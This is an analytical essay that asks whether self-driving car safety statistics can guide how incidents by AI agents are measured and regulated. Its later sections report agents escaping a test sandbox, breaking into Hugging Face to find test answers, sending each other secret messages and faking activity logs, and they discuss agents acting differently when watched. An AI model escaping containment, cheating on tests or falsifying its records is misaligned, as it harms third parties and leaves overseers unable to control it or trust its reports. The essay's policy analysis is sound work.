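In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, the engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, argued that the AI in cars works on the same principles as a chatbot's language model. In her account, the language model guesses the next word and the car's AI guesses the next steering input, without either understanding the situation.

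Self-driving technology has since become more like other AI systems. Waymo started with many specialized models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and moved towards fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further and use a single neural network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo tried that approach too but decided it wasn't safe enough.

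Driving is still very different from the work of a general-purpose agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. A Waymo can only drive, and only where the company has chosen, while an agent can write code, log in to accounts and send messages, and its user picks the task. Waymo's record may also owe a lot to design choices that have no counterpart in a language model, such as its mix of sensors. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cameras alone aren't enough. The company says its safety data validate all ten lessons, but it's impossible to tell from one fleet's good record which design choices produced it.

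### Whether the harm stayed low

Waymo's injuries per mile have stayed low, but their fall over time is small enough to be due to chance. In a wider set of Californian data, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found that incidents per million automated miles also declined between December 2020 and November 2024. If there were no real trend, chance would still produce an apparent trend at least that steep about 27% of the time.

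Waymo's record is also long partly because Waymo stayed in business. Uber sold its self-driving unit and General Motors closed Cruise, so their records stop early. A company launching a new kind of AI system can't know in advance whether it will turn out more like Waymo or Cruise.

### Lessons that others have drawn

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driving as a central example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop in which better software produced better data, which was then used to improve the software. This took AlphaZero a few hours, but it took cars more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the one before. Narayanan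 and Kapoor expect other AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that unsafe companies lose. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and failed. The essay attributes much of this difference to safety. That is plausible for Cruise, but the company was hurt by the suspension of its permit, so regulators deserve more credit than the "small but helpful role" the essay assigns them. Tesla fits the pattern less well. The essay describes it as aggressive and leaves the consequences open, but daily use of its driver assistance doubled in early 2026.

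Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their essay notes that people still dispute whether social media's recommendation algorithms caused particular harms. After a crash, it is usually much clearer what failed and whose product it was.

Cummings used the same industry to warn that coding errors replace driving errors, that failures are hard to predict, that statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement, that models need constant maintenance, and that stopped cars can disrupt a whole city. One of her examples is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software had predicted where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected correct data from the car's laser sensor.

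Several of these warnings have held up. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software update, and its cars blocked emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut. But Cummings wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, and the later IIHS study found no such excess for Waymo. Her contrast between a language model that talks nonsense and a car that can kill is weaker now that language models can act on other people's computers.

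Forecasters have also used driving as a base rate for when AI will arrive. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), Paul Christiano compared the slow arrival of driverless cars with the prospects for transformative AI. He wrote that seven years of predictions had taught him to give some sceptical assumptions more weight, but not much more. His comparison is about when the technology arrives, and a technology that arrives late can still be dangerous.

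The clearest reason for not treating cars as typical is that California has collision reports and mileage figures, which Abraham and colleagues call "unavailable elsewhere in the AI incident landscape". They compared the state's reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Anyone relying on news stories, the main source for most AI systems, would have had little idea when crashes were becoming more or less common.

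### Six conditions, tested on one incident

The driving record depended on conditions that other AI systems may not share. An attack in July 2026 shows how far those conditions hold for general-purpose agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in a "sandbox" meant to have no internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting the sandbox to the outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to their test.

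| Condition | Automated cars | General-purpose agents, judged by this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Yes, including many minor crashes | Laws exist, but California did not require a report |
| Unit of exposure | Miles | None agreed |
| Limited harm per failure | Mostly, for a single crash | Little harm this time, but no natural limit |
| Gradual expansion | City by city | The failure came before release |
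| Human baseline | Disputed but usable | None |
| Permits that regulators can withdraw | Yes | No |

California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the attack arguably fell outside this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A California official told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.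 By contrast, a robotaxi company must report damage as minor as a dented bumper if it exceeds $1,000.

**Exposure.** When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nobody outside the company can turn that number into a rate. The attack itself could be counted as one incident, as the 700 agents that took part, or as the more than 17,000 automated actions that Hugging Face recorded. Crash rates count vehicles, so the closest equivalent would be the 700 agents.

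The amount of use is just as hard to define. An agent has far less opportunity to do damage in an hour of summarizing documents than in an hour with hacking tools and no filters. When Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, they had no measure like mileage, so they estimated use from how many programmers had bookmarked eight software projects.

Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm from the attack as limited, and nobody was physically injured. But a car can only hit what is near it, while an agent on the internet can reach many machines, and copies of it can work together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss, though they see the concentration of power as the bigger problem. When the worst failure could be thousands of times more harmful than a typical one, a low incident rate is little help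 in estimating the total harm. Cars carry some of this risk too, because shared software can cause failures in clusters.

Waymo could watch its cars in one city before opening the next. Developers also test AI models before release, but with OpenAI's agents the test itself caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important ones, but these agents took access that nobody had given them.

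Software can also spread much faster than cars. Suppose a developer runs agents for a million hours without a break-in. The true rate could still be as high as 3 per million hours by the 95% test that RAND applied to road deaths. If customers then ran the agents for a billion hours in the first year, that rate would mean 3,000 break-ins. Waymo took almost six years to go from 74,000 driverless miles to 271 million, and could have stopped at any point.

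Robotaxis benefit from being compared with drivers who speed, drink and text, but the comparison would be much harder for AI agents that replace careful professionals. For example, companies hire people to test security. Nobody publishes how often those people break into an unrelated company to cheat on a test, but the rate is presumably close to zero because doing so is a crime.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the pedestrian crash. OpenAI needed no permit to run its test, so the state had none to suspend. Almost four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face hack, California sued to make the company change its business practices, as KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

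OpenAI's agents are more like robotaxis than deepfakes in that a known company controls them. Abraham and colleagues point out that a few companies run identifiable fleets of cars, so "when a regulator called, someone answered". Programmers, however, had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority could act, and reported deepfake incidents stayed above their earlier level for the last 43 months of the study. OpenAI can withdraw or change a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can do that for an agent built on a model that anyone may download.

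### Creating the conditions by law

Most of these conditions did not exist for self-driving cars either when Google began its project in 2009. State and federal regulators introduced the reporting rules one by one over the next 17 years. Lawmakers could do the same for AI agents, and may find it easier with the road rules as a model.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected or alarming events before anyone is hurt, including those involving unreleased models. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and adjust the rules as they learn. Routine reports could be periodic and anonymized to limit the burden. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OpenAI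 itself has asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

These proposals concentrate on incidents, but to calculate a rate, regulators would also need to know how long agents ran and what they had access to. Agent-hours, reported separately for agents with and without internet access, would be a crude measure, as miles are for cars. A licensing system like California's for cars could then limit how fast a developer expands. Lawmakers can't create a human baseline where nobody has kept records, and the only way they can reduce the harm a single failure might do is to restrict what agents can access.

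### Systems that respond to being measured

A harder objection is that a rate is useful only if it stays roughly the same when nobody is measuring it. Waymo's crash rate can change with the streets or the software, but nothing suggests that its cars drive differently because someone is counting crashes. AI agents may behave differently when they are being watched. Suppose an agent breaks its rules once in a million tasks when it detects monitoring and once in a thousand when it doesn't. It would commit about one violation in a million monitored tasks, then about a thousand in the next million if they were unmonitored. More monitored data would make the estimate of the first rate more precise but wouldn't help estimate the second.

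Agents can also interfere with the count of failures. Mission Local reported that during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. In Cruise's case, people left the dragging of a pedestrian out of the crash reports, but the car's video still showed it. If a system can alter its own records, its worst failures may be the most likely to go missing.

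Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They note that developers can examine a model's internals and that AI can help detect deception. If detection works well enough, counts will include hidden failures and failure rates will be meaningful again. The evidence from the July attack is mixed. Outside investigators did discover the faked logs. But OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards. The 80 known incidents could therefore be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

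Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. On the road, police and other drivers provide a similar check on what a company reports. If victims had to report break-ins by AI agents, regulators would have a count that doesn't depend on the developer's logs, though it would miss any intrusion the victim didn't notice.
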